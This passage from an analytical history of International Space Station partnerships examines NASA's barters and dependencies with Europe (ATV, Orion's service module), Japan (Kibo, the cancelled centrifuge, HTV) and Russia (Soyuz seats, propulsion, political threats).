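NASA regarded these barters as extensions of an existing partnership, in which both sides would adapt as the design developed, but its partners treated them as fixed-price contracts. The two sides had worked out the exchanges from early and often incomplete cost estimates, and some partners then relied on those estimates to sign fixed-price contracts with their own suppliers. When the design changed, these partners had no money to cover the changes, and the disagreements often halted work.

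Suppose ESA has promised a node in return for a launch, and NASA then changes how the node connects to its neighbour. ESA's costs go up, but it still receives only one launch. A partner in that position has good reason to argue over every change.

Jacobs and See also found that partners felt less responsible for hardware that NASA would eventually own. They recommend against bartering for newly developed equipment that one partner will hand to another. They would instead have a partner supply oxygen, for example, and keep ownership of the machine that makes it, which gives the partner an incentive to make the machine reliable and cheap to run. Where costs are well understood, they prefer cash contracts. Russia never finished a set of training models that it owed NASA under a barter, but delivered them once NASA put them under contract.

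NASA compiled this account from its own offices, and a European manager would probably have described the nodes differently. Some of the "changes" that the partners resisted were requirements NASA had left blank and later filled in. The report partly acknowledges this by advising NASA to keep money ready to compensate partners for work outside the original deal.

### Cargo ships as rent

Europe's other large barter on the station was much closer to what Jacobs and See recommend, though ESA planned it years before they wrote. Europe covered its 8.3% share of the common operating costs with the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship of about twenty tonnes that could dock by itself.

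Europe owned each ATV throughout its mission, and ESA launched it on an Ariane 5 from French Guiana and controlled it from Toulouse. The ship brought food, water, air, fuel and equipment, and used its engines to push the station into a higher orbit. NASA credited the service against what Europe owed. After some months the crew filled the ship with rubbish, and it burned up on its way down.

The partners valued all this in kilograms delivered to orbit. Jacobs and See call that an artificial unit and ask what should happen if it drifts far from the real cost of a delivery, or from what the delivery is worth to the partner that receives it. The station agreements contained no ready answer. A partner that meets its obligations in kilograms risks its own rocket becoming expensive compared with everyone else's.

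Five ATVs flew between 2008 and 2014 and delivered more than thirty tonnes. Losing them would have hurt the other partners more than losing Columbus. Apart from the ATV, only Russia's Progress ships could refuel the station, and an ATV carried far more than a Progress. The Shuttle's retirement in 2011 made every remaining cargo ship more valuable. But NASA was already paying American companies to develop substitutes, and the first, SpaceX's Dragon, reached the station in 2012.

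### The module that powers Orion

Five ATVs did not cover Europe's costs for the whole life of the station. ESA could have built more of them, but its governments wanted to fund something new. NASA was developing Orion, a capsule to carry astronauts to the Moon, and needed a service module, the section behind the capsule that holds the engines and supplies.

In January 2013 NASA announced that ESA would provide the module for Orion's first Moon flight, with a design based on the ATV, according to Wikipedia's *European Service Module*. This first module counted towards Europe's station costs up to 2020. ESA's *Orion and the European powerhouse* (2018) traces the arrangement to the station partnership and calls the module a "critical element".

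Orion's European Service Module provides the crew's air and water, controls the temperature and generates electricity from four solar arrays. It has 33 engines. According to ESA's *Europa impulsa la misión Artemis II a la Luna* (2026), one main engine makes the large changes of speed, eight auxiliary engines correct the orbit and can replace the main engine if needed, and 24 small ones turn the ship. Without the module, Orion could not reach the Moon or keep a crew alive on the journey.

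Europe thus went from supplying a laboratory that the station could do without to supplying hardware that NASA needed to fly Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. An American company could have designed a replacement, but developing and testing it would have taken years, and Artemis flights would have had to wait until it was ready.

The new barter did not apply the lesson of the nodes in one respect, because the module becomes American property. Airbus, which assembles the modules in Bremen, reports that Europe formally transferred the first one to the United States in December 2020. This does not seem to have weakened Europe's sense of responsibility, perhaps partly because ESA expected to supply a series of modules and European engineers would monitor each one in flight.

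Airbus puts ESA's investment in Orion at about €2 billion and has contracts for six service modules. De Selding's *ESA buys 3 service modules for NASA's Orion crew-transport vehicle* reports that the fourth, fifth and sixth cost about €210 million each, around 16% less than the last module ESA had bought individually. Most of the money stays in Europe, where more than a hundred suppliers work on the project.

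The astronaut flights Europe was to receive in return have been less certain. European Spaceflight's *ESA to Repurpose European Service Module and Earth Return Orbiter* reports that the service modules, together with parts for Gateway such as the I-Hab living module, were to secure places for three Europeans on missions to Gateway, a small station planned for lunar orbit. NASA suspended Gateway in 2026, and it may never be built.

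In November 2025 Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, said the places would go to a German, a French and an Italian astronaut, with the German first, Space Daily reported. DLR's *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025), a German government account of that meeting, describes the promise slightly differently, saying that a German would be the first European to fly around the Moon.

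Artemis III was to have been the first landing, but in February 2026 NASA turned it into a test of docking and landing equipment, according to CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?* On 9 June NASA named an Italian, Luca Parmitano, as the pilot. He will dock Orion with two prototype lunar landers in Earth orbit, according to ESA's *Luca Parmitano* (2026). It is a prominent job on an important flight, which NASA hopes to launch in mid-2027. But the flight will not take a European to the Moon, so the German promise, as DLR words it, can still be kept.

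### Artemis II and Orion's future

Artemis II, the first crewed Orion flight, launched from Florida on 1 April 2026. About 25 hours later, the European module's main engine fired to send the ship towards the Moon. The burn was accurate enough that the crew could skip two planned course corrections, according to ESA's *European Service Module team meets Artemis II crew* (2026). Engineers from ESA and Airbus monitored the module around the clock from the Netherlands. The crew returned safely in Orion on 10 April, according to Norris's *Future Orion Plans Emerge As Spacecraft Assembly Accelerates*.

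The module did what NASA needed. Europe had less to show the public because the crew, three Americans and the Canadian Jeremy Hansen, included no Europeans. The module also burns up before splashdown, so only the American capsule returns to Earth.

Europe's place on the critical path gave it little say over whether the United States kept Orion. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to end Orion after Artemis III, although ESA had already ordered modules for three later flights. Congress funded Artemis IV that July. By the end of the year NASA expected to keep using Orion until Artemis VI in the early 2030s and then switch to commercial vehicles, according to *Europe passes record-breaking space budget while NASA hit with deep cuts*.

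Europe could not do much about the White House's proposal by threatening to withhold its modules, because the threat would matter mainly to an agency that wanted to fly Orion, and the White House wanted to stop. Congress rescued the mission, probably more because it supported a great deal of work in the United States than out of any concern for ESA.

The pressure has since moved to the Space Launch System, the American rocket that launches Orion. About a week before Artemis II flew, NASA asked rival companies what they could offer instead (Fortune, 2026). In June SpaceX said that its Starship could propel Orion to the Moon (Lausson, 2026, *Cette annonce surprise de SpaceX sonne-t-elle le glas de la fusée géante*). That would replace the rocket but keep the capsule, and so might keep the European module too, whereas a Starship that carried the crew all the way would need neither the capsule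 nor the module.

Orion's service module cannot take the spacecraft into a low orbit around the Moon and still bring it home, a weakness that directly affects Europe. The limit stems largely from NASA's original requirements, because an earlier lunar plan left the braking to a separate lander. The Space Review's *Three steps forward but one step back* argues that Gateway existed mainly because this limit meant Orion had to meet the landers in a higher orbit.

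According to *La NASA prépare une solution à un vieux problème d'Orion* (Loupia, 2026), NASA is preparing a more powerful rocket stage to take Orion closer to the lunar surface. That is good news for the service module, because NASA is unlikely to improve a ship it plans to abandon immediately. But it also weakens the case for Gateway, where Europe was supposed to have three places.

Orion looks fairly secure for the next few years. In July 2026 the fourth European module was at Kennedy Space Center, where technicians were preparing it for Artemis IV, now the first planned landing, according to ESA's *Moon bound powerhouse* (2026). CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that NASA revised its plans again in October to improve the chances of landing in 2028. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also warned that the agency would not "preserve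 technologies whose time has passed" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). That sentence did not mention Orion, but it is unlikely to reassure suppliers of Orion parts.

ESA has responded by trying both to deepen the arrangement and to prepare for its end. It wants to order more service modules, according to Aviation Week's *Europe Plans More European Service Module Purchases*. It has also proposed turning the design into a cargo tug that could fly without Orion. The Space Review reports that ESA hopes to barter deliveries by Argonaut, a planned European cargo lander, for places on a landing.

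Italy has separately committed more than US$5 billion to a habitat for NASA's planned Moon base, and Isaacman says two Italians will walk on the Moon in return (Parsonson, 2026, *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*). Isaacman called it a "good deal". Italy's commitment is far larger than ESA's investment in Orion, but Italy has been promised trips to the lunar surface, which ESA's agreement for Gateway did not offer.

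Europe is also paying to regain the ability to deliver cargo to the station, which it gave up when the last ATV flew. In September 2026 ESA signed a contract worth up to €760 million with a European firm, The Exploration Company, for a capsule to carry cargo there and back. The first €310 million pays for a demonstration flight, and the rest would buy two more. ESA (2026) presents the capsule as a step towards European autonomy in space, which was also the aim of Hermes and the free-flying laboratory forty years ago.

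## Japan and the Kibo laboratory

Japan got much closer to its original plan than Europe did. Its laboratory, Kibo, is the largest module on the station and has its own outside platform, robotic arm and airlock. Japan also built cargo ships to cover its share of the common costs. Its one large loss was a centrifuge it was building for NASA, which decided in 2005 that it no longer needed one.

### Why Japan joined

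Japan had almost no experience of human spaceflight when Reagan invited it to join the station. In April 1985 a committee of its Space Activities Commission, which advised the government, gave four reasons to accept. Japan would acquire advanced technology, promote the next generation of science, contribute to international cooperation and find practical uses for conditions in orbit. The list appears in JAXA's *宇宙にかける「きぼう」* (2011), a history by people who worked on the programme. JAXA, Japan's space agency, took over from an earlier agency, NASDA, in a 2003 merger.

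In some personal reflections, Saito, one of the contributors, describes Japan as joining the advanced space nations at a time of trade disputes with Washington. Japan's standing and its alliance with the United States therefore mattered as well as the science.

In 1984 NASA suggested that Japan might buy a standard module. Japan had decided the year before to plan on developing its own. Its satellite rockets relied on imported American technology, and it had learned how little the suppliers would disclose. Buying a module would probably have been quicker, but Japanese engineers would have learned much less.

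Critics in Japan complained that the plan relied too heavily on the United States. Saito replies that Japan could hardly learn human spaceflight without working closely with the Americans, and that it sought as much independence within the partnership as its resources allowed. Japan designed its own laboratory, with clearly defined interfaces to the rest of the station, and planned its own supply ship and data link. But in 2002 a government council confirmed that Japan would have no human spaceflight programme of its own for about ten years, so the station was its only way to gain human spaceflight experience.

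Japan had to wait on other countries before it could launch Kibo. Every August from 1996 to 2002, the Space Activities Commission postponed the launch, mostly because of American reviews and Russian delays. The main laboratory reached Florida in mid-2003 and stayed there for five years. Three Shuttle flights between March 2008 and July 2009 carried Kibo into orbit.

Japan's astronauts flew about as often as its 12.8% share implied. They began 14 long stays between March 2009 and August 2025, or one every 15 months. The share implies one every 15 or 16 months with a crew of six, which was the crew size for most of that period, and one every 12 months with a full crew of seven.

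### The platform, the arm and the airlock

Experiments on Kibo's outside platform sit in open space and draw power, cooling and data links from the laboratory. According to NASA's *ISS External Payload Accommodations*, a standard site can hold a 550-kilogram experiment, and a large site can hold one of more than two tonnes. NASA can use five sites.

Kibo's advantage was having an external platform, an arm and an equipment airlock together. An astronaut can put an experiment into the airlock from inside the laboratory and the arm can collect it from the outer door, so nobody has to go on a spacewalk. JAXA's *Roles of participating countries* slightly overstates the case by calling the platform unique, since Columbus and the station's main girder also hold experiments outside.

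In October 2012 Japan began using this equipment to release small satellites. The crew loads them into a spring-loaded case, slides the case into the airlock and lets out the air. The arm then picks up the case and points it away from the station, and a controller opens the lid so that the spring pushes the satellites out. Cosmonauts had already released small satellites by hand during spacewalks, but for several years only Japan had a routine way to release them without a spacewalk.

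NASA was one of the main beneficiaries. It let an American company, Nanoracks, sell satellite launches through the Japanese airlock. Nanoracks then built a larger airlock of its own, which reached the station in December 2020. Japan's speciality had attracted enough customers to justify building a substitute, which took about eight years to arrive.

Japan also used Kibo to give other countries access to space. In 2018 JAXA released Kenya's first satellite from Kibo under a programme it runs with the United Nations. Another programme, J-CUBE, offers satellite releases through a Japanese university consortium. JAXA also reports that in March 2024 it gave the Philippine space agency coriander and spearmint seeds that had flown in space, for use by students and researchers. In October 2026 JAXA invited ideas for the 2027 round of Asian Try Zero-G, in which astronauts carry out simple experiments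 proposed from around Asia.

Few of these countries could offer Japan hardware in return. Japan instead gained goodwill and a position as Asia's route to the station, a standing that Canada and Europe did not have. This gave Japan little leverage over NASA, because running the station did not depend on projects such as Kenyan satellites or Philippine herbs.

### The centrifuge barter

Japan had to reimburse NASA for launching Kibo, and early in 1996 it asked to pay in kind. In May NASA proposed that Japan build a centrifuge for biological research. Formal talks began in October and went slowly because the two sides had very different estimates of what the Shuttle flights and the centrifuge would cost.

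*JEM打上げ費のオフセットに係るNASAとの原則合意について* (Japan's Science and Technology Agency, 1997) sets out the agreement in principle between Japan and NASA. NASA would launch Kibo on three Shuttle flights. In return, Japan would supply the centrifuge, a module to house it and a sealed workspace called a glovebox. It would also supply one H-IIA rocket launch, for a payload yet to be chosen, and eight connecting units for experiments on Kibo's platform.

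Japan expected its engineers to gain experience designing, testing and proving the safety of another crewed module. The project's budget was about ¥43 billion, according to JAXA's history.

A centrifuge in orbit simulates gravity by spinning. This one had a radius of 1.25 metres, so its rim would reach Earth's gravity at about 27 turns a minute and the Moon's at about 11. Biologists wanted it mainly to provide a control group. If some mice on the station were kept weightless and others at Earth gravity, both groups would have experienced the same launch and radiation, so any difference between them would more likely come from gravity. According to JAXA, the rotor could hold eight animal or plant habitats and produce between 0.01 and 2 times Earth's gravity.

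In 2002 a NASA review ranked the centrifuge among the facilities NASA most needed to launch. In January 2004 President George W. Bush told NASA to finish the station, retire the Shuttle by 2010 and return people to the Moon. NASA then began looking for Shuttle flights to drop and research to stop funding.

The warning signs came from the American side of the project. In August 2005 NASA ordered Orbitec, a small company in Wisconsin, to stop work on the animal habitat for the centrifuge, SpaceNews reported. NASA also ended the company's work on a plant habitat. The animal habitat contract was worth US$33 million, a small fraction of what Japan was spending, but without habitats the Japanese centrifuge would have had little to spin. NASA said it had not yet decided about the centrifuge itself.

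Masanori Shinano, an official at Japan's science ministry, warned in March that cancelling the centrifuge could damage public confidence in the space programme and make future projects with the United States harder. This was a fairly mild political threat. That autumn NASA told its partners that its new exploration plans did not require the centrifuge. SpaceRef's *NASA Internal Memo* (2005) shows that the agency moved research money that October to speed up its new crew ship.

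By then Japan had built much of the hardware. JAXA's report for the financial year that ended in March 2006 describes the progress on each part.

| Part | Job | State when work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Glovebox | Sealed workspace where two astronauts could handle specimens | Flight unit assembled, main tests finished |
| Rotor | Spin the habitats | Detailed design review under way, main rotating structure built, prototype tests half done |
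| Module | House the rotor, glovebox and specimens, about 10 tonnes in all | Main sections of the hull made, final welding begun |

How much Japan had spent is less certain. Shinano put JAXA's investment at about US$700 million, but the original budget of ¥43 billion was worth only about US$390 million at 2005 exchange rates. Costs may have risen, or Shinano may have been counting other parts of the barter, such as the rocket launch.

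After the centrifuge was cancelled, JAXA asked NASA to guarantee the three Shuttle flights that Japan had been working to pay for, and NASA's revised plan kept all three. By agreement, JAXA handed over equipment and parts that it had bought or made, then recorded the development as complete. In effect, NASA accepted an unfinished centrifuge as payment. JAXA's medium-term plan still listed the H-IIA launch as part of the bargain.

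It is hard to say how much Japanese pressure contributed to this. NASA already intended to honour its commitment to launch the European and Japanese laboratories, and it could hardly blame Japan for failing to deliver something that NASA had cancelled. The revised schedule also moved both laboratories earlier in the launch order. FlightGlobal's *Hubble omitted as timetable for ISS assembly agreed* gives the plan the partners endorsed in March 2006, with Kibo due in 2008.

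Japan did not obviously lose money on the barter, but it missed some of the other benefits. Its engineers never got to operate the module or prove that the rotor worked in orbit, and Japan had no second achievement to show the public. Shinano said Japanese researchers had no plans to use the centrifuge, but members of JAXA's own advisory committee said in October 2005 that losing it would hurt life science badly. NASA would have owned the centrifuge, so Japanese researchers' access would have depended on NASA.

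NASA could drop the centrifuge more easily than Europe's nodes because nothing else on the station needed it. Dropping Harmony would have left Columbus and Kibo with nowhere to attach. The centrifuge's value also depended on an American research programme that one administration supported and the next cut. Japan could not easily have found another use for it, because its own rockets and cargo ships could not deliver a ten-tonne module and the habitats were American.

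Japan later put a much smaller centrifuge in Kibo, as part of a habitat for mice. JAXA's *きぼう利用プラットフォーム中間評価 「健康長寿研究支援プラットフォーム」 報告書概要*, a review of this research, counts 11 missions. JAXA can now run the mouse experiments itself, but the review says it still relies on American facilities and NASA's support, and should rely on them less. However, JAXA decides whether the programme continues, which it could not decide for the larger centrifuge.

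### Paying the rent with HTV

Japan covered its share of the common operating costs mainly with the H-II Transfer Vehicle (HTV), an uncrewed cargo ship. By late 1995 the two agencies were converging on a ship that could carry about six tonnes, including food and external equipment such as batteries. In 1997 planners feared that HTV might have to carry 12 or 13 tonnes a year, which would have required at least two ships. By 2003 the estimate of Japan's contribution to common cargo was six tonnes or more a year, which meant about one ship.

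The first HTV reached the station in September 2009 with about 7,400 pounds (3.4 tonnes) of cargo, according to Defense Media Network. Unlike Europe's ATV, it could not dock by itself, so the crew caught it with Canadarm2.

Japan's HTV cargo ship had a wide hatch and an open bay for equipment to be used outside the station. *Japan's ISS Program Status*, a 2005 JAXA paper, called HTV's abilities essential for keeping the station going after the Shuttle retired. That proved largely right, because from 2011 HTV was the only cargo ship in service that could deliver both full-size laboratory racks and the largest replacement parts for the station's exterior.

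The batteries were the most important of these parts. The station runs on them whenever it passes through Earth's shadow, and the old ones were wearing out. Between 2016 and 2020, four HTVs delivered 24 large lithium-ion batteries to replace them. NASA could probably have adapted another ship to carry them, but that would have taken time and money. During those years the station depended more on Japan's cargo service than it ever had on Kibo.

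The ninth and last HTV flew in 2020. Its replacement, HTV-X, was late. It needed Japan's new H3 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 2023. The first HTV-X launched on 26 October 2025 and reached the station safely, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *JAXA launches next-generation HTV-X cargo vehicle to the International Space Station* (2025). EEJournal reports that it carried more than 20 projects sponsored by the station's American national laboratory, and that JAXA plans several more flights. Japan had gone five years without a cargo flight, which is a risk for any partner that relies on its own rockets to meet its obligations to the station.

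### Staying until 2024, then until 2030

Japan had a chance to renegotiate each time the United States proposed extending the station's operation. In December 2015 it agreed to stay until 2024. Three Japanese ministers and the American ambassador jointly issued the terms in *Japan-United States Space Cooperation and the International Space Station Program* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2015).

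Under the agreement, the two countries will make more use of each other's equipment and data, and will find new uses for HTV and HTV-X. The agreement also supports more cooperation with developing space nations in the Asia-Pacific, "possibly through utilization of ISS resources", which gave American backing to what Japan was already doing with Kibo. It describes the station as a symbol of "political, strategic and diplomatic significance", so the alliance was still a large part of the deal thirty years after Japan joined.

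The promises about money were weaker. Japan wanted new technology, such as a small capsule for returning experiments to Earth, to count towards its share of common costs. The agreement only allows the two sides to discuss this as part of a future adjustment, if the American government finds it useful.

The timing should have helped Japan, because the station could not easily have lasted until 2024 without new batteries, and the first HTV to carry them was due a year later. Yet the published terms give Japan no larger share and no new power over decisions. Either Japan did not press for more, or it got something the two governments did not publish.

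On 18 November 2022, Japan agreed to extend its participation in the station again, until 2030, and at the same ceremony signed an agreement on its part in the lunar Gateway, according to JAXA's *NASA and Japanese Government sign the Gateway Implementing Arrangement* (2022). It was the first partner to follow the United States in committing to 2030. The Gateway agreement gave Japan one astronaut flight, compared with three for Europe, according to SpaceNews' *Japan agrees to space station extension and Gateway contributions*.

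Japan also wanted a Moon landing. The agreement did not include one, though Vice President Kamala Harris said it brought a landing "one step closer", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Japan Agrees to Extending ISS to 2030, Reaffirms Artemis Contributions*. Japan obtained a promise of landings only later, when it offered a lunar rover.

### A module on someone else's station

Kibo will come down with the rest of the station, and Japan does not plan to replace it with a station of its own. In 2022 JAXA compared four options: a Japanese station, a joint platform with the United States and private companies, buying services on an American commercial station, and relying on short visits and uncrewed satellites. It preferred the joint platform because of cost and the freedom to choose its own work.

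In September 2023 JAXA chose the trading company Mitsui to study a Japanese module that would attach to an American commercial station. Mitsui set up a subsidiary, Japan LEO Shachu, in July 2024 to develop the module, but had not yet named a host station. HTV-X was expected to bring supplies. Mitsui had invested in one American station company, Axiom Space, while Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a partner in the study, was working with another, Sierra Space.

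Japan could choose among several possible host stations, which it never could with Kibo, at least until it designs the module to fit one of them. But the Japanese firms would negotiate directly with American companies, with their government in a supporting role. The 1998 treaty gives Japan its share of power and crew time on the present station. On a commercial station, Mitsui would have to secure those rights in a contract that also specifies what happens to the module if the station's owner runs out of money.

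## Russia as a partner the station could not run without

Russia is the only partner besides the United States whose hardware the station has needed from its first day in orbit. It supplied engines, the first living quarters and an escape capsule, and from 2011 to 2020 its Soyuz spacecraft was the only way for astronauts to reach the station. No junior partner's contribution was as hard to replace. Russia used that position to gain money and a good deal of independence, and the United States spent billions of dollars to end its dependence on Russia.

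### The invitation of 1993

By early 1993, American and Russian plans for new space stations were both in trouble. Some of President Clinton's advisers wanted to cancel the American station, and in March he told NASA to design a cheaper one. Russia had operated its Mir station since 1986 but could hardly afford the planned successor. Also in March, the heads of the new Russian Space Agency and of Energia, the leading Russian company in human spaceflight, suggested merging the two projects (Logsdon and Millar, 2001, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*).

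The White House liked the idea of a larger Russian role in the station mainly for foreign policy reasons. It wanted to support President Boris Yeltsin's reforms, keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile states, and stop Russia from exporting missile technology. In 1992 a Russian company had agreed to sell India two rocket engines and the know-how to make more, which Washington considered a breach of an international agreement on missile exports. The United States let the talks on space cooperation stall until Russia gave way. On 15 July 1993 Russia cancelled the transfer of know-how, though it still delivered the engines. The next day the two space agencies agreed to study such a role.

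Russia therefore made a concession to join the station, at a time when it badly needed foreign money and NASA did not yet depend on Russia. The United States probably gained only modest wider political benefits. In 2000, for a study NASA commissioned, Logsdon and Millar brought together specialists on Russia and security to assess these benefits. Most saw large effects on the Russian space industry, which had moved to civilian control and accepted export rules, but much smaller effects on Russian policy in general.

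The existing partners joined the process late. On 2 September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed an agreement on human spaceflight, and their space chiefs unveiled a picture of a new station with American and Russian parts at its core. The United States formally told Canada, Europe and Japan its intentions on 16 October. By the time all the agencies first met, on 7 November, NASA and the Russians had signed a technical plan. The partners jointly invited Russia on 6 December, and it accepted ten days later. Logsdon and Millar write that Washington had worked out the new relationship "essentially on a bilateral basis", while keeping its partners informed.

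Inviting Russia required the junior partners' agreement, but they were in a poor position to refuse. The station had survived in the House of Representatives by one vote that June. A year later, with Russia in the project, it won a similar vote by more than a hundred. The cheaper design must have helped too, but Canada, Europe and Japan could reasonably believe that Russia's entry had saved their hardware.

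The existing partners still resented how Russia joined. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) reports "considerable strain" with these partners, who were already annoyed by years of American design changes and cost increases. Some Europeans feared that the United States and Russia would form a bloc and leave ESA in a secondary role, according to Down To Earth's *Russia's role raises hopes and fears*. The partners also had to rewrite much of the 1988 framework.

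### What Russia supplied

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, NASA expected Russia's participation to let the partners finish the redesigned station 15 months sooner. The station would also have a quarter more usable space, 42.5 kilowatts more power and a crew of six instead of four. NASA had to accept a more steeply inclined orbit so that Russian rockets could reach the station from Kazakhstan, although the Shuttle could carry less to that orbit.

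The first module, Zarya, provided power and propulsion from November 1998. A Russian company built it, but the United States paid for it and owns it. Zvezda, the Russian service module, followed in July 2000 with sleeping quarters, life support and engines. A crew could move in only after Zvezda was in place, and the first one arrived on a Soyuz that November.

Propulsion is the Russian contribution that the station has always needed. The thin air at an altitude of about 400 kilometres slows the station and makes it sink. Every so often an engine has to push it back up, usually one on a Russian Progress cargo ship or on Zvezda. American gyroscopes, heavy spinning wheels, keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel, but they can absorb only so much turning force before thrusters, mainly on the Russian side, have to help.

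| Job | Russian hardware | Other ways to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the first modules | Zarya, then Zvezda | An American module that NASA ordered but never launched |
| Housing the first crews | Zvezda | None ready in 2000 |
| Raising the orbit | Zvezda and Progress | The Shuttle until 2011, Europe's ATV from 2008 to 2014, American cargo ships more recently |
| Escape in an emergency | Soyuz | SpaceX's Crew Dragon from 2020 |
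| Carrying crews | Soyuz | The Shuttle until 2011, Crew Dragon from 2020 |

Even before 2011, the Shuttle was a less dependable alternative to Soyuz than it looked. After the loss of Columbia in February 2003, NASA grounded the fleet for more than two years, during which Soyuz carried every station crew.

### What Russia got for it

Russia has full use of its own segment and its three crew places, and it has one of the station's two main control centres, at Korolyov, near Moscow. Jacobs and See report that Russia was reluctant to integrate fully into the boards on which the junior partners sit, and preferred to settle most matters with NASA directly. They add that NASA's chair rarely used the right to decide without consensus, since NASA had no power under the agreements to compel a partner to act against its own interests. This protected every partner, but Russia benefited most because it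 ran the station's engines.

Russia also received cash, although the partners otherwise tried to avoid cash payments. In 1993 the United States agreed to pay it US$400 million for services, including American stays aboard Mir. The Office of Technology Assessment puts NASA's purchases from Russia in the financial years 1994 to 1997 at nearly US$650 million. The money was partly meant to help Russia meet its obligations to the station.

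NASA later paid much larger sums for seats on Soyuz. The table shows the average price per seat for each year, calculated by dividing the yearly totals in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016) by the number of seats. The figures for the last years are contract prices for flights that had not yet taken place.

| Launch year | Seats | Average price per seat, US$ million |
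|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 25.1 |
| 2007 | 1 | 21.8 |
| 2008 | 1 | 21.8 |
| 2009 | 6 | 25.2 |
| 2010 | 6 | 26.4 |
| 2011 | 6 | 37.4 |
| 2012 | 6 | 51.0 |
| 2013 | 6 | 55.8 |
| 2014 | 6 | 60.3 |
| 2015 | 6 | 60.8 |
| 2016 | 6 | 70.7 |
| 2017 | 5 | 76.3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 81.1 |

These 64 seats cost about US$3.4 billion. They carried Canadian, European and Japanese astronauts as well as Americans, so the junior partners' crew rights also depended on NASA's contracts with Russia. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), a later audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, put the highest seat price up to 2020 at about US$86 million.

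NASA gave several explanations as the price rose. When NASA agreed to pay US$55.8 million a seat for 2013 and 2014, a spokesman said that Russia had to build more capsules for the extra flights, according to The Moscow Times' *Cost of U.S. Astronauts' Ride on Russian Rockets Soars*. Associated Press' *Russian rocket ride* (2011) reports that officials blamed inflation for the next rise, to almost US$63 million. Both explanations have some merit. The station's crew had doubled to six in 2009, which meant four Soyuz launches a year instead of two.

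The price of a Soyuz seat more than tripled between 2006 and 2018, and most of the increase was probably due to NASA having no alternative. American consumer prices rose by only about a quarter over the same period. The rouble lost roughly half its value against the dollar between the contract of April 2013, at about US$71 million a seat, and that of August 2015, at about US$82 million, so Russia's costs in dollars should have fallen, even allowing for Russian inflation. The price for 2012, the first full year without the Shuttle, was nearly twice that for 2010.

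Russia's leverage over seats brought it money, but it is much harder to find an American decision about the station's design or purpose that Russia changed by threatening to withhold them.

### How the United States reduced its dependence

The United States started looking for substitutes before the first crew moved in. Russia was so short of money that Zvezda fell more than two years behind schedule, and without it the first modules would eventually have run out of fuel and fallen out of orbit. NASA had the US Naval Research Laboratory prepare an Interim Control Module that could steer the station and keep it in orbit temporarily, but it had no living quarters. NASA also paid Russia US$60 million in 1998, formally for crew time and storage space, which helped keep work on Zvezda going. Zvezda reached orbit, and the Interim Control Module was never launched.

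As early as 1995, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* warned that Russia's contribution was so large that the United States would have very limited means to compensate if Russia failed to deliver it. NASA had traditionally been expected to control the critical path of its big programmes, but Jacobs and See found in 2004 that partners' hardware would probably end up on it at some point, whatever policy NASA adopted at the outset. In Russia's case, the definition of "critical path" had kept shifting, so NASA had trouble telling Congress which Russian items the station depended on.

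Jacobs and See advise NASA to define these dependencies early and decide how much dependence it can accept for each activity, given the partner's experience and stability. If a partner is to supply a critical item, NASA should plan for the possibility that the item is not delivered, and include that plan in the documents it uses to approve the partnership. They do not recommend keeping partners off the critical path altogether, because sharing critical work could make a larger programme possible.

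NASA did not follow this advice well with crew transport. It began funding American companies to develop crew ships in 2010, a year before the Shuttle retired, and hoped to use them from 2015. Congress then gave the programme only 38% of the money requested for the financial years 2011 to 2013, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Commercial Crew Program* (2013). Technical problems at Boeing and SpaceX caused further delay. The inspector general calculated in 2016 that meeting the original date would have saved NASA nearly US$1 billion on Soyuz seats for 2017 and 2018.

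By late 2019 NASA was close to running out of Soyuz seats. A Soyuz took three years to build, and Russia was planning fewer flights because it expected the American ships to be ready. NASA also needed Congress to renew a legal waiver before it could buy more seats from Russia. For about six weeks in spring 2020, Chris Cassidy was the only astronaut on the non-Russian side of the station, until SpaceX's Crew Dragon brought two more Americans on 31 May.

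Developing a substitute for Soyuz took ten years. By August 2019 NASA had awarded US$8.5 billion for developing SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner and for their first working flights, more than twice what it had spent on Soyuz seats. According to *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon*, the inspector general estimated that a seat would cost about US$55 million on Crew Dragon and US$90 million on Starliner, so only Crew Dragon undercut Soyuz. The stronger argument for the spending was that Russia could no longer decide whether Americans reached the station. The NASA Office of Inspector General warns that NASA has since become dependent on a single launch provider again, this time an American company.

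### The threats of 2014 and 2022

Russia's position was probably at its strongest in the spring of 2014, when it annexed Crimea. According to ATO.ru's *Russian-U.S. space cooperation under threat*, NASA suspended its contacts with the Russian government on 2 April but exempted work on the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans send their astronauts up by trampoline. In May he said Russia would reject an American request to keep the station operating beyond 2020.

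Russia never stopped flying NASA's astronauts, and in 2015 it agreed to stay until 2024. Ending the flights would have left NASA with no way to send a crew, but it would also have cost Russia more than US$360 million a year. Russia also could not easily have carried on alone, because its segment drew much of its electricity from American solar panels and its main laboratory, Nauka, did not reach orbit until 2021.

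Rogozin's threats may have helped win funding for commercial crew, the American substitute. Congress had given the programme less than half of what the White House requested for 2012, but it provided the full US$1.24 billion requested for 2016. NASA had signed the main contracts with Boeing and SpaceX by then, so Congress may have been responding to the contracts as much as to the threats.

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Rogozin pointed to the station's dependence on Russian engines. By then he headed Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, and he asked on social media who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if the West blocked cooperation. He later said that normal relations between the partners required an end to sanctions. Russia stayed in the partnership even though the sanctions remained.

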